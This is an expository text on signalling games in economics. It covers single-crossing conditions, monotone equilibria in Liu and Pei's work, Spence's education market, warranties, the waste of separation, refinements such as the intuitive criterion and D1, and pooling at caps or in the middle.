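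By the second part of the theorem, if there are at least three types, the strict form of the condition holds if and only if, for every menu and every way of breaking ties, the types choosing each option form an interval. The following cases, for three types choosing between x and y, show how the conditions differ.

| Sign of D for the low, middle and high type | Single-crossing differences | Strict form | Types for which each option is optimal form an interval | Types choosing each option form an interval however ties are broken |
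|---|---|---|---|---|
| −, 0, + | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 0, 0, + | yes | no | yes | no |
| +, 0, + | no | no | yes | no |
| 0, −, + | no | no | no | no |
| +, −, + | no | no | no | no |

In the fourth case, the low type is indifferent, so the violation is not strict, but interval choice still fails. Kartik and colleagues note that their definition of a strict violation is therefore slightly stronger than necessary for the result.

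Interval choice is closely related to monotone choice under a suitable order. Kartik and colleagues show that, if no two options are equally good for every type, single-crossing differences hold if and only if the options can be ordered so that best choices from every menu rise with type. This equivalence holds without an exception for indifference. The order places x above y when the higher types are the ones who favour x, so it may be unrelated to how long or difficult the courses are.

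In Spence's market, costs and wages determine which workers get more education. Suppose the strict single-crossing condition holds, every worker dislikes education and likes higher wages, and employers pay expected productivity. Then, for any two education levels in use, all workers at one level are at least as productive as all workers at the other. If the less productive group had more education, its members would earn no more than the other group, so they would do better by switching to the lower level. The more productive group must therefore have more education.

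Strict single-crossing differences also reduce the number of incentive constraints to check. Kartik and colleagues observe that it is enough to check that no type gains by imitating an immediate neighbour. With ten types, this leaves 18 constraints out of 90.

For example, suppose that workers of productivity 1, 2 and 3 choose 0, 1 and 3 units of education, at a cost of s/θ, and earn their productivities. The least productive worker is indifferent between 0 and 1 unit, and the middle worker between 1 and 3. The raise for going from 1 unit to 3 only just compensates the middle worker, so it is too small for the least productive worker, whose education costs more. Choosing 3 units would give that worker a payoff of 0, compared with 1 from either 0 or 1 unit.

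### Separation, uniqueness and efficiency

The order of the signals does not determine how many types share each one. Zeng (2025), in *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games*, analyses an example from Cho and Sobel in which half the workers have productivity 2/3 and half have productivity 1. Workers can take a course, which costs the low type 1/2 and the high type 1/4, and employers pay expected productivity. Single crossing holds, and there are three equilibria if we count those that differ only in employers' beliefs after unexpected signals as one.

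| Equilibrium | Low type | High type | Low type keeps | High type keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separating | no course | course | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| Partly pooling | no course | course with probability 2/3 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Pooling | no course | no course | 5/6 | 5/6 |

In the partly pooling equilibrium, a quarter of the workers without the course are high types, so everyone without the course earns a wage of 3/4. A high type also keeps 3/4 after paying for the course, so it is willing to randomise. The high type is at the top of the pool and sometimes sends the higher signal.

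Both types are better off in the pooling equilibrium than in either of the others, and employers break even in all three. Yet no one can gain by deviating alone from the separating equilibrium. A high type who skipped the course would be taken for a low type and earn only 2/3.

Separation can be wasteful even when low types are very rare. Kreps and Sobel consider a market in which 99 per cent of used cars are good. To separate themselves, the owners of good cars must still offer a warranty long enough to deter the owners of bad ones, because the incentive constraint does not depend on how many bad cars there are. In Spence's market, if one worker in a hundred is a low type, separation leaves high types with at most 1.5, although everyone could earn 1.99 without education.

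In other games, full separation is impossible. In one of Liu and Pei's examples, a favourable response raises either type's payoff by 2, while sending the high signal lowers the high type's payoff by 1 and the low type's by 1.5. If the signal revealed the type, the receiver would respond favourably only to the high signal, and a low type could gain 0.5 by imitating the high type.

When more than half the senders are low types, this game has an equilibrium in which everyone sends the low signal, the receiver never responds favourably, and all payoffs are zero. In another, all high types send the high signal, along with an equal number of low types. The receiver responds favourably to the high signal with probability 3/4. The expected benefit from sending it is then 1.5, so low types net zero and high types net 0.5. The receiver's expected payoff is zero in both equilibria. Here, unlike in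 Zeng's example, the high type does better when the signal conveys some information, and nobody does worse.

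## Can a higher type send a lower signal although the condition seems to hold?

A higher type can send a lower signal if the condition concerns only the cost of the signal. The proof that higher types never send lower signals relies on single crossing over signal–response pairs. Liu and Pei use the name Spence–Mirrlees for a different property, strictly increasing differences in type and signal for a fixed response. A game can have this property and still have an equilibrium in which the higher type sends the lower signal.

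### Students with the wrong degrees

In Liu and Pei's main example, a student privately knows whether they are a coder type or a manager type, and chooses either an MS in statistics or an MBA. An employer sees the degree and assigns the student a job as a data analyst or account manager. The student and the employer always receive the same payoff, so their interests never conflict.

| Student's type | Degree | Payoff to each from the analyst job | Payoff to each from the managerial job |
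|---|---|---|---|
| Coder | MS | 4 | 2 |
| Coder | MBA | 3 | 1 |
| Manager | MS | 1 | 3 |
| Manager | MBA | 2 | 4 |

Let the coder be the higher type, the MS the higher signal and the analyst job the higher response. Taking the MS instead of the MBA raises a coder's payoff by 1 and lowers a manager type's by 1, whichever job follows. The payoffs therefore have increasing differences in type and signal.

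In one equilibrium, coders take the MS and become analysts, manager types take the MBA and become managers, and everyone gets 4. But there is another equilibrium in which coders take the MBA and manager types take the MS. The employer makes MBA graduates analysts and MS graduates managers. Nobody gains by deviating:

- A coder gets 3 from the MBA and the analyst job. The MS would lead to the managerial job, which would give the coder 2.
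- A manager type gets 3 from the MS and the managerial job. The MBA would lead to the analyst job and a payoff of 2.
- The employer infers that an MBA graduate is a coder, and gets 3 by assigning the analyst job and 1 by assigning the managerial job.
- The employer infers that an MS graduate is a manager type, and gets 3 by assigning the managerial job and 1 by assigning the analyst job.

Students take the degree they like less because it leads to the job they want. Both sides would prefer the other equilibrium, but a coder who was the only one to switch to the MS would look like a manager type.

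The usual restrictions on beliefs cannot rule this equilibrium out. As Kreps and Sobel explain, these restrictions limit what the receiver may infer from signals that no type sends, and here some students take each degree. The equilibrium also does not depend on a tie. Each of the four comparisons holds by at least 1, so it remains an equilibrium if each payoff changes by less than 0.5.

### Why this does not contradict the proof

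The game violates single crossing over pairs of signal and job. A manager type prefers the MS with the managerial job, worth 3, to the MBA with the analyst job, worth 2. Since the MS is the higher signal, single crossing would require the coder to prefer the MS with the managerial job too. But the coder gets only 2 from that pair and 3 from the MBA with the analyst job.

This cannot happen when the payoff is separable, because comparing two types cancels out the value of the response. The two versions of the condition are then equivalent if responses vary enough to make any type indifferent between any two signals.

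Without separability, either version can hold while the other fails. Suppose that a worker of type θ who gets s units of education and a wage w has the payoff θ²w − θs. Another unit of education lowers the payoff by θ, which is more for higher types, so increasing differences in type and signal fail. But each unit of wage adds θ² to the payoff, so the worker needs a raise of only 1/θ to accept the extra education, and this raise is smaller for higher types. Single crossing over pairs of education and wage therefore holds, and higher types never get less education than lower types.

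### Three features behind the reversal

Liu and Pei trace the reversed equilibrium to three features of the game.

- *The players move in sequence.* Each degree therefore comes with its own job. If the employer had to assign the job without seeing the degree, students would simply take the degree they prefer.
- *The value of the response depends on the sender's type.* Suppose instead that the analyst job were worth D more than the managerial job to both types. A coder would give up the MS for the analyst job only if D were at least 1, and a manager type would give up the MBA for the managerial job only if D were at most −1.
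- *The receiver cares about the type.* For a given type of student, the degree has no effect on which job is better for the employer. An employer who did not care about the type would have no reason to make the job depend on the degree.

Most signalling games have the first and last of these features. Spence's model lacks the second, because a higher wage is worth the same to every worker.

The reversal can occur even when the variables are complements. In the example, both players' payoffs are *supermodular* in type, degree and job, meaning that raising one of these variables never lowers the gain from raising another.

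The reversal can occur even when coders and manager types do not want different jobs. Liu and Pei show this with a second example, in which both types find the MS harder and neither ever prefers the analyst job. The MS burdens coders 1 unit less than manager types, whichever job follows. But the managerial job is worth more to manager types. Among students with an MS, a manager type values the managerial job 3 units more than the analyst job, while a coder values the two equally.

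In the reversed equilibrium of this game, manager types take the MS to get the managerial job because this gives them 3, while the MBA and the analyst job would give them 2. Coders take the MBA and the analyst job, which give them 2, because the MS and the managerial job would give them only 1. Manager types are the lower type and bear the higher cost, but they also have more to gain from the managerial job.

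### A condition that rules out the reversal

Liu and Pei call the sender's payoff *monotone-supermodular* if it meets two requirements.

1. It falls strictly as the signal rises and rises strictly as the response rises.
2. It has strictly increasing differences in type and signal, and increasing differences in type and response.

Higher types thus find higher signals less costly than lower types do, and they care at least as much about getting a better response. The condition does not restrict the receiver's payoff or how the signal affects the value of the response.

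Neither of the job examples meets Liu and Pei's condition. In the game where coders and manager types want different jobs, no ranking of the jobs suits both types. In the other game, the managerial job would have to be the higher response, but the lower type gains more from it. Liu and Pei do not prove that their condition is necessary, but their counterexamples show that none of its parts can be dropped.

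By their Theorem 1, every equilibrium is monotone when the sender's payoff is monotone-supermodular and the receiver has only two responses, even if the receiver randomises. To prove it, suppose that a low type θ₁ sends s₁ while a high type θ₂ sends a lower signal, s₂. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that the receiver chooses the better response after s₁ and s₂, respectively.

1. The low type could have avoided the cost of the higher signal by sending s₂. It sends s₁ only if this makes the better response more likely, so p₁ > p₂.
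2. Now divide the move from s₂ to s₁ into two stages. In the first, the signal rises while the probability of the better response stays at p₂. Both types lose, but the high type loses strictly less.
3. In the second stage, the probability rises from p₂ to p₁. Both types gain, and the high type gains at least as much.
4. Over both stages, the high type therefore does strictly better than the low type. The low type does not lose from the move, since it chose s₁, so the high type would strictly gain by switching to s₁. That contradicts its choice of s₂.

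The proof uses only the sender's incentives, so the result still holds when receivers have private information about their own preferences. It also holds outside equilibrium, as long as all sender types expect the same response to each signal.

An ordinal condition on sure outcomes cannot replace increasing differences here. In another of Liu and Pei's examples, sending the higher signal lowers the high type's payoff by 2 and the low type's by 1, while receiving the better response instead of the worse one raises their payoffs by 4 and 3, respectively. If the higher signal were certain to turn the worse response into the better one, both types would gain 2 by sending it. Such comparisons between sure outcomes satisfy strict single crossing.

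But suppose the higher signal raises the probability of the better response only from 1/3 to 2/3. The high type then expects a benefit of 4/3, less than its cost of 2, and the low type expects a benefit of 1, equal to its cost. Liu and Pei construct an equilibrium with these probabilities in which the high type always sends the lower signal and the low type sends the higher one half the time.

### Why a third response matters

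With three responses, even a monotone-supermodular payoff does not guarantee a monotone equilibrium. Liu and Pei's counterexample has a small parameter ε, and setting it to 0.1 gives the sender these payoffs.

| Type and signal | Best response | Middle response | Worst response | Even chance of best and worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High type, higher signal | 1.9 | 0.8 | −0.3 | 0.8 |
| High type, lower signal | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
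| Low type, higher signal | 1.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.05 |
| Low type, lower signal | 1.9 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.35 |

The payoff is monotone-supermodular. Both types prefer the lower signal and better responses. For each response, switching to the higher signal reduces the high type's payoff by 0.1 less than the low type's. For each signal, every improvement in the response raises the high type's payoff more than the low type's.

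Suppose the receiver chooses the middle response after the lower signal, and either the best or the worst response with equal probability after the higher one. Both types then get 1 from the lower signal, but the higher signal gives the high type 0.8 and the low type 1.05. So the low type sends the higher signal, and the high type sends the lower one.

The receiver has no reason to deviate either. The lower signal reveals the high type, and the receiver's best reply to that type is the middle response. The higher signal reveals the low type, and the receiver is then indifferent among all three responses. Liu and Pei report that a non-monotone equilibrium also exists when the receiver instead has strict preferences at that point. In that equilibrium, the low type always sends the higher signal and the high type randomises.

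The low type sends the higher signal because it likes the gamble. The worst response is almost as good for this type as the middle one, so it risks little. If it sent the lower signal in both cases, it would value the gamble at 1.35 and the middle response at 1. Given the gamble, sending the higher signal lowers its payoff by 0.3 on average, which is less than the 0.35 it gains from the gamble. The high type values the gamble and the middle response equally, so it will not accept a lower payoff from signalling to get the gamble.

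The proof of Theorem 1 fails at its first step. With two responses, every type prefers a higher probability of the better one. With three, types can disagree about whether the gamble is better than the middle response, because the gamble makes both the best and the worst response more likely. This problem does not arise if responses are never random, because all types rank any two responses the same way. Han, Sam and Shin (2021) find in *Monotone Equilibrium in Matching Markets with Signaling* that the monotone-supermodular condition on the sender's payoff is enough in a large market where receivers do not randomise.

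### Receivers who mix only neighbouring responses

Liu and Pei offer two ways to restore monotonicity when there are more than two responses. One is to restrict the receiver's payoff so that, under any belief about the sender, at most two responses are optimal and they are adjacent in the ranking. The random responses that could be optimal can then be ranked too. For example, a mixture of the second and third jobs on a ladder is always at least as good for the worker as a mixture of the first and second. Of two mixtures of the second and third jobs, the better one gives more weight to the third.

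By Theorem 2, every equilibrium is monotone if the receiver's payoff has this property, the responses are fully ranked and the sender's payoff is monotone-supermodular. The proof is essentially the same as with two responses, because a type that accepts the disutility of a higher signal must again be getting a better distribution of responses.

The property must hold for every belief, including uncertain ones. Suppose an employer gets 5, 1 and 0 from placing one type of worker in the first, second and third jobs, and 0, 1 and 5 from placing another type. Each type has a single best job, and the employer's payoff falls with distance from it. But an employer who thinks the two types are equally likely expects 2.5, 1 and 2.5, and so might randomise between the first and third jobs.

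A strictly concave payoff avoids this. If the employer's loss is the squared distance between the assigned job and the worker's ideal one, an employer who cannot tell whether the ideal job is the first or the third chooses the second. Zeng also assumes strict concavity and has the receiver choose from an interval, so the receiver has only one best response to each belief.

### Senders who rank random responses alike

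The other approach restricts only the sender's payoff. For any fixed signal, all types must agree on which of two random responses is better, and higher types must care at least as much about the difference. Liu and Pei call this *increasing absolute differences over distributions*. The three-response example violates this condition because the low type strictly prefers the gamble to the middle response, while the high type is indifferent.

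By Theorem 3, every equilibrium is monotone if the sender's payoff has this property and is monotone-supermodular. The shared ranking replaces the condition on the number of responses in Theorem 1. A higher signal directly lowers the sender's payoff, so a low type that chooses one must prefer the random response that follows. All higher types prefer that response by at least as much, and the higher signal lowers their payoff by less.

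Liu and Pei also show exactly which payoffs have the property. They are those of the form

u(θ, s, a) = v(θ, s) f(s, a) − c(θ, s),

where v is never negative and never falls as the type rises. The function f determines how the sender ranks random responses after a given signal, and it is the same for all types. The function v determines how much each type cares. Separable payoffs are the special case in which v is constant and f depends only on the response.

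This form allows talent to affect the value of a job. A job with good promotion prospects may be worth more to a talented worker, who is more likely to be promoted, and education may further improve the worker's chances. Both effects can be included in v.

Kartik, Lee and Rappoport (2018), in *Single-Crossing Differences on Distributions*, obtain monotone equilibria by requiring single crossing over all lotteries that combine wages and education. Neither this requirement nor Liu and Pei's implies the other. For example, the payoff θV(a) − s/θ − t(s), where t(s) is a tuition fee that rises with education, satisfies Liu and Pei's requirement but generally not Kartik, Lee and Rappoport's, because the relative weights on the wage, the effort and the fee vary with type in too many ways.

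### Cho and Sobel's earlier lemma

Thirty years earlier, Cho and Sobel had proved a monotonicity lemma for a class of signalling games in which the value of the response may also depend on the type. They assume single crossing over pairs and also that the receiver's payoff has a single peak for every belief, so the receiver never randomises.

The lemma does not cover the coder game because the game violates single crossing over pairs. The three-response example satisfies single crossing over pairs with sure responses, but its equilibrium requires the receiver to randomise. For sure responses, a monotone-supermodular payoff always has single crossing over pairs, because a type is willing to send a higher signal only if it gets a better response, and every higher type then gains strictly more from the change. Liu and Pei's theorems thus add results for random responses but require a stronger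 condition on the sender.

Elsewhere in their article, Cho and Sobel point out that even if all types rank sure responses the same way, the types may disagree about random ones. They add that this disagreement disappears if the receiver only mixes adjacent responses.

### Warranties

Liu and Pei apply their theorems to a firm that knows the quality of its product. The firm decides how much to advertise, how long a warranty to offer and how much to refund if the product breaks down. A consumer then decides how many units to buy at a fixed price.

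Suppose the price is 1 and the warranty promises a full refund if a unit breaks down within a year, which happens with probability 0.4 for low-quality units and 0.1 for high-quality units. If production costs nothing, the low-quality firm keeps an average of 0.6 per unit sold with the warranty, and the high-quality firm keeps 0.9. If either firm could sell ten units without a warranty, the low-quality firm would offer one only if it could then sell at least 17 units, while the high-quality firm would need to sell only 12.

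Here the high-quality firm can offer the warranty at lower cost and gains more from each additional sale, as the monotone-supermodular condition requires. If the condition holds in full, each of the three theorems covers a different case. Theorem 1 applies if the consumer buys at most one unit, and Theorem 2 if each further unit is worth less to the consumer than the one before. Theorem 3 applies if the firm's profit is its margin per unit times the number of units sold, minus the cost of advertising, and the margin rises with quality.

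The order can reverse if the high-quality firm earns less per sale. Suppose high-quality units cost 0.8 to make and low-quality units cost 0.1. With the warranty, the high-quality firm earns 0.1 per unit instead of 0.2, and the low-quality firm earns 0.5 instead of 0.9. If the warranty raised sales from 10 to 19 units, the low-quality firm's profit would rise from 9 to 9.5, while the high-quality firm's would fall from 2 to 1.9. Only the low-quality firm would want to offer the warranty, although it costs that firm four times as much per unit sold as it costs the high-quality firm.

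Liu and Pei suggest that differences in the value of a sale may help explain why several studies from the 1980s found longer warranties on worse products. Other economists had attributed the pattern to competition between firms or to careless use by customers with a warranty.

When a signal has several components, as in this application, the theorems' conclusions are also weaker. They rule out only the case in which the better firm's choice is lower in at least one component and higher in none. A better firm might therefore advertise more but offer a shorter warranty.

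Liu and Pei illustrate this with a separable payoff, four types and two kinds of costly action, which can be thought of as two courses. In equilibrium, the lowest type takes neither course and the highest takes both. The second-lowest type takes only the first course, which costs it 0.9, because the second would cost it 2. The next type up takes only the second course, which costs it 1, even though the first would cost it 0.8, because the second leads to a better response.

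## How far do types separate, and where do pools remain?

Single crossing orders signals by type, but it does not determine how many types send each one. That depends on the types' costs, the highest signal available and what the receiver would infer from an unexpected signal.

### Separation when types vary continuously

Spence's market with two types has a range of separating equilibria. With a continuum of types there is only one, apart from differences in beliefs about unused signals, because every type has neighbours who could imitate it at almost no extra cost. In *How Wasteful is Signaling?*, Frankel and Kartik (2026) analyse the standard model, in which types run upwards from 0. A sender of type θ whom the receiver takes for type θ̂ gets a benefit V(θ̂) and incurs a cost C(s, θ) for the signal s. The benefit rises with θ̂ from V(0) = 0. The payoff is separable and the marginal cost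 of the signal falls with the true type θ, so the Spence–Mirrlees condition holds.

In the textbook case the benefit is θ̂, a wage equal to perceived productivity, and the cost is s/θ. Let s(θ) be the signal that type θ sends in a separating equilibrium, and compare this type with a slightly more productive one, θ + h. Imitating the more productive type would raise type θ's wage by h, so the extra signal must cost type θ at least h. Type θ + h must be willing to pay for that same extra signal, so it must cost this type at most h. The two constraints together give

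θ ≤ [s(θ + h) − s(θ)] / h ≤ θ + h.

As h shrinks to zero, both bounds approach θ, so s′(θ) = θ. The lowest type sends 0, because the receiver could not think any worse of it and a positive signal would only cost it money. The solution is therefore

s(θ) = θ²/2.

A worker of productivity 1 gets half a unit of education and one of productivity 0.5 gets an eighth. The education costs them 0.5 and 0.25, half the wage in each case.

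The formula is the limit of the bound for a finite list of productivities. Under that bound, each type needs (θ₂ − θ₁)θ₁ more education than the type just below it. If productivities are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, these steps add up to 0.45 units for the most productive worker. Finer lists bring the total closer to 0.5.

For general benefits and costs, it is easier to let type θ choose which type θ̂ to imitate. Its payoff is then V(θ̂) − C(s(θ̂), θ), and in equilibrium θ̂ = θ must be the best choice. Setting the derivative with respect to θ̂ to zero at that point gives the differential equation

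s′(θ) = V′(θ) / C_s(s(θ), θ), with s(0) = 0,

where C_s is the marginal cost of the signal. Signals rise quickly with type where a better reputation is worth a lot or where the signal is cheap.

This derivation assumes that s(θ) has a derivative, which followed from the incentive constraints in the textbook case. Mailath (1987), in *Incentive Compatibility in Signaling Games with a Continuum of Types*, showed that differentiability follows in general, given one of two further conditions. One is an initial value for the sender's strategy, such as s(0) = 0. The other is a monotonicity condition similar to single crossing. This second condition is also necessary and sufficient for some strictly monotone strategy to satisfy the incentive constraints. The signal cannot jump at any type because the types just above the jump would signal much more than those just below it for almost the same wage,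 and would do better to imitate them.

### From neighbours to all other types

The differential equation ensures only that no type gains by imitating its closest neighbours. As with a finite list of types, single crossing extends this to every other type. If we use the equation to replace V′(θ̂), the effect on type θ of imitating a slightly higher type than θ̂ becomes

s′(θ̂) [C_s(s(θ̂), θ̂) − C_s(s(θ̂), θ)].

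When θ̂ is below θ, type θ̂ has the higher marginal cost, so the bracket is positive and type θ gains by moving up towards its own signal. When θ̂ is above θ, the bracket is negative and type θ gains by moving down. Type θ's payoff therefore has a single peak, at its own signal. In the textbook case, a worker of productivity 0.5 gets a net payoff of 0.25 from choosing their own signal, 0.21 from imitating a worker of productivity 0.3, and 0.16 from imitating one of productivity 0.8.

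If higher types had higher marginal costs, the same equation would give each worker the worst choice instead of the best. Suppose the signal costs s(1 + θ). The equation then gives s(θ) = ln(1 + θ), and a worker of productivity 0.5 who sent this signal would lose about 0.11. The same worker would break even by imitating the lowest type and lose only 0.04 by imitating a worker of productivity 1.

With several kinds of signal, checking only neighbouring types may not be enough, even if higher types have lower marginal costs for each kind. In an example from Cho and Sobel, workers can take up to one unit of each of two courses. The following table uses one possible value for the highest productivity.

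| Worker's productivity | Cost of a unit of the first course | Cost of a unit of the second course |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The least productive workers take no course and keep 1. The middle workers' least costly way to separate from them is to take a full unit of the second course, which leaves them with 1.75. The most productive workers need only 0.9 units of the first course to deter the middle workers, but the least productive could then take the same 0.9 units, earn 2.2 and keep 1.3 instead of 1. The most productive must therefore take more, a full unit of the first course and 0.2 units of the second. The constraint that determines their choice comes from the least productive workers, who are not the adjacent type.

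### How much of the benefit separation burns

Frankel and Kartik measure waste as the cost of a type's signal divided by the benefit that it would get if it could reveal itself for free. In the textbook case this ratio is one half for every type. They find a general formula for benefits and costs of the form

V(θ̂) = kθ̂^β and C(s, θ) = D(s)θ^(−σ).

Here k is the size of the stakes. D(s), the difficulty of the signal, can be any smooth function that rises from zero without limit. A type that is one per cent higher gets a benefit about β per cent larger and has a cost about σ per cent lower for the same signal. Both β and σ must be positive.

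Substituting these forms into the differential equation gives

D′(s(θ)) s′(θ) = kβθ^(β+σ−1).

The left side is the rate at which D(s(θ)) rises with type. Adding it up from type 0 gives D(s(θ)) = [β/(β + σ)] kθ^(β+σ). Multiplying by θ^(−σ) gives the cost of the signal, which is [β/(β + σ)] kθ^β, and dividing by the benefit leaves

waste = β/(β + σ).

With β = 1, waste is 25 per cent if σ = 3, 50 per cent if σ = 1 and 91 per cent if σ = 0.1. As σ approaches zero, waste approaches the whole benefit. A higher type with only a slight cost advantage must spend almost all it would gain from being recognised, because lower types with nearly the same costs would imitate anything less. The same holds with two types in the equal-cost version of Spence's market, where the only education level that could separate them leaves high types no better off than low ones.

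Neither the stakes nor the difficulty of the signal appears in the formula. If the cost is s²/θ instead of s/θ, a worker of productivity θ gets about 0.71θ units of education instead of θ²/2, but still incurs a cost of θ/2. Changing D changes only the signal levels, because each type must still incur the same cost to deter the types below it. Frankel and Kartik conclude that making a college entrance test uniformly harder or easier need not change the share of the benefit that applicants lose to signalling costs, whereas increasing the advantage of able applicants would lower it.

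More competition raises β. Suppose N candidates, with types spread evenly between 0 and 1, compete for one prize that goes to whoever seems to be the highest type. A candidate who passes for type θ̂ beats all the others with probability θ̂^(N−1), so β = N − 1. If σ = 1, waste is (N − 1)/N, which is a half with two candidates and nine tenths with ten.

The result that stakes and difficulty do not matter requires cost to be the product of a term for the signal and a term for the type. For waste to be the same for every type, the ratio of β to σ must also be constant. If β and σ vary with type, waste at any type is a weighted average of β/(β + σ) over all lower types, so it can be bounded even when the exact costs are unknown. For example, if β = 2 and σ is between 1 and 3, waste is between 40 and 67 per cent.

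Separation can be better than pooling even when waste is high, because employers may be able to use the information. In an extension of Frankel and Kartik's model, firms invest more in workers whom they believe to be more productive. When β = 2, separation creates more total value than pooling if the standard deviation of types divided by their mean exceeds √(2/σ). For types spread evenly between 0 and 1, this requires σ > 6. A wider spread of types makes the information more valuable but leaves the waste ratio unchanged, because the ratio does not depend on how common each type is.

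### Why single crossing leaves many equilibria

The same market also has an equilibrium in which nobody gets any education. If productivities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, employers pay everyone the average, 0.5, and would assume that anyone with some education has productivity 0. As in the two-type market, single crossing does not rule out this belief, because it is about signals that nobody sends. Kreps and Sobel describe this as a receiver who "threatens with beliefs".

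Employers' pessimistic beliefs can also sustain equilibria in which high types get more education than they need to separate. In Spence's two-type market, high types who separate at 1.5 units of education do not drop to 1.2, because employers would take a worker with 1.2 units for a low type.

A belief of this kind is hard to defend. A low type that chose 1.2 units would keep only 0.8 even if employers paid the full wage of 2, less than the 1 it gets without education. A high type paid 2 would keep 1.4, more than its current 1.25. In 1987, In-Koo Cho and David Kreps turned this argument into a two-step test, the *intuitive criterion*. The test applies to an equilibrium and a signal that nobody sends in it.

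1. Find the types that would do worse by sending this signal than they do in equilibrium, whatever the receiver then believed about the sender.
2. Suppose the receiver rules those types out. If some remaining type would then be sure to gain by sending the signal, the equilibrium fails the test.

When half the workers are low types, pooling without education also fails. Everyone earns 1.5 in the pool, while getting 0.8 units of education would leave a low type with at most 1.2 but a high type with as much as 1.6. The only outcome that passes is separation with the least education, in which high types get exactly one unit. Economists often call it the Riley outcome, after John Riley.

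With three types, the test can be too weak. Suppose workers of productivity 1, 2 and 3 are equally common, and s units of education cost s/θ for a worker of productivity θ. In one equilibrium, the two lower types get no education and earn 1.5, while the highest type gets three units, earns 3 and keeps 2 after the cost of education. A worker of productivity 2 would like to stand out from those of productivity 1 by getting 0.9 units. But if employers paid the highest possible wage, 3, for 0.9 units, a worker of productivity 1 would also gain by getting them. The test's first step therefore does not rule out productivity 1, and employers may still believe that a worker with 0.9 units has productivity 1.

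### How D1 assigns unexpected signals

The stricter rule known as D1 asks which types would gain under the widest range of responses. It rules out a type if some other type would strictly gain from the unexpected signal under every response that would make the first type at least willing to send it. When everyone prefers higher wages, this comes down to comparing the lowest wages at which the types would be willing to deviate. For 0.9 units of education in the three-type example, these wages are:

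- 2.4 for productivity 1;
- 1.95 for productivity 2;
- 2.3 for productivity 3.

Under D1, employers attribute the signal to a worker of productivity 2 and pay 2. This worker then keeps 1.55 instead of 1.5, so the equilibrium fails.

Cho and Sobel show how single crossing makes D1 favour high types. Suppose type θ₂ sends signal s in equilibrium and gets response a. Let s′ be a higher signal that nobody sends, and let θ₁ be any type lower than θ₂.

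1. Consider any response a′ that would make θ₁ willing to switch to s′. The pair (s′, a′) must be at least as good for θ₁ as its equilibrium payoff.
2. θ₁ could have sent s, so its equilibrium payoff is at least what it would get from (s, a). It therefore likes (s′, a′) at least as much as (s, a).
3. By single crossing, the higher type θ₂ strictly prefers (s′, a′) to (s, a), and so would gain by switching to s′.
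4. This holds for every response that would make θ₁ willing to switch, so D1 rules θ₁ out.

After an unexpected signal above s, the receiver can thus disregard every type below θ₂. Step 3 may fail if indifference curves cross twice.

D1 breaks up pools. If all workers with productivities between 0 and 1 pool without education, employers pay them the average, 0.5. Under D1, employers would attribute a tiny amount of education to the highest type and pay 1, so a worker of productivity 1 would get it. In general, the highest type in any pool can raise its signal slightly, with almost no loss, and get a response at least as good as if it had revealed its type. A pool can therefore survive only at the highest available signal, where no type can signal more.

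Cho and Sobel prove this for finitely many types under four main assumptions:

- signals and responses vary continuously;
- every type prefers higher responses;
- the receiver's best response is unique and rises with the sender's type;
- single crossing holds over pairs of signal and response.

If there is also a signal that no lower type would send even to be taken for the highest type, all types separate, and each does at least as well as in any other separating equilibrium. Cho and Sobel report that Garey Ramey obtained a similar result for an interval of types.

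Continuity of the signals matters because the argument relies on a signal only slightly higher than the pool's. In the earlier example with a single course, which costs a high type 1/4, the pooling equilibrium survives D1 because the course is the only higher signal and costs the high type more than it would gain by revealing itself. Continuity of the responses matters too. If an employer can offer only two wages, a slightly better opinion of a worker may not change the offer.

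### Pools at a cap

Many signals have an upper limit. A school system may offer no further degree, and a firm that signals low costs by charging a low price may be unable to charge less than zero. In the textbook case, suppose types are spread evenly between 0 and 1 but no one can send a signal above 0.3.

The pool at the cap must start below about 0.77, even though types up to that point could still send θ²/2. If only the types above 0.77 pooled, senders at the cap would earn about 0.89 on average, and a type just below 0.77 could join them by raising its signal very slightly. The signal must therefore jump where the pool starts, by enough to keep lower types out.

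Let t be the lowest type in the pool. Separating leaves it with t/2. In the pool it would earn the average of t and 1, at a cost of 0.3/t. It is indifferent when

(1 + t)/2 − 0.3/t = t/2,

which gives t = 0.6. Types below 0.6 separate by sending θ²/2, so their signals go up to 0.18. Types above 0.6 all send 0.3 and earn 0.8. Nobody sends a signal between 0.18 and 0.3. For type 0.6, jumping from 0.18 to 0.3 costs 0.2 and raises the wage by 0.2.

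D1 does not rule out this equilibrium. Suppose someone sends 0.24. Type 0.6 would do so for a wage of 0.7, and every other type would need more (0.73 for type 0.5 and 0.725 for type 0.8, for example). The receiver therefore attributes the signal to type 0.6 and pays 0.6, which is too little to attract any type.

The cap makes nobody worse off in this example. Types below 0.6 behave as before, and type 1 keeps 0.5 with or without the cap. Types in between gain because they either save more on the signal than they lose in wages or get a wage increase that exceeds the extra signalling cost. Type 0.8, for example, keeps 0.425 instead of 0.4. But if most of the pool's members instead had productivities close to 0.6, the wage at the cap would be lower and the highest types could lose.

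Limits on responses can have the same effect. In the matching market that Han and colleagues study, a legal ceiling on wages may be too low for all types to separate. Low types then separate while all types above a threshold send the same signal, with a jump at the threshold. Han and colleagues compare this with a model by Navin Kartik in which lying is costly and senders exaggerate their type. The highest types in that model run out of higher types to imitate, so they pool.

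### A pool in the middle

Pools can form in the middle if the receiver thinks best of middling types. Bernheim's *A Theory of Conformity* (1994) studies people who care about both consumption and social status, which depends on what others infer about their predispositions from their behaviour. The most respected predisposition lies in the middle, so people on both sides shift their behaviour towards it. If status matters enough, many people with different tastes conform to a single standard there, though those with more extreme tastes do not. If status matters little, nobody conforms. Experimenters have since looked for this bunching in the laboratory.

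A simple version shows why the middle acts as a cap. Suppose tastes t are spread evenly between −1 and 1. Someone with taste t who chooses action x loses (x − t)² by departing from their taste. They also lose λ times the square of the taste others attribute to them, or its average if others cannot tell exactly, where λ measures how much status matters. Single crossing holds because raising x adds less to the first loss for people with a higher t.

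In a separating equilibrium, people at the two extremes follow their own tastes, since others already think the worst of them. Everyone else moves towards the middle to avoid looking more extreme than they are. This equilibrium exists as long as λ is at most 1/4. If λ = 0.5, a person with taste 0.21 would have to choose 0, which leaves no actions for those with tastes between 0 and 0.21. They could not distinguish themselves by going past 0, because they would look like people with tastes on the other side.

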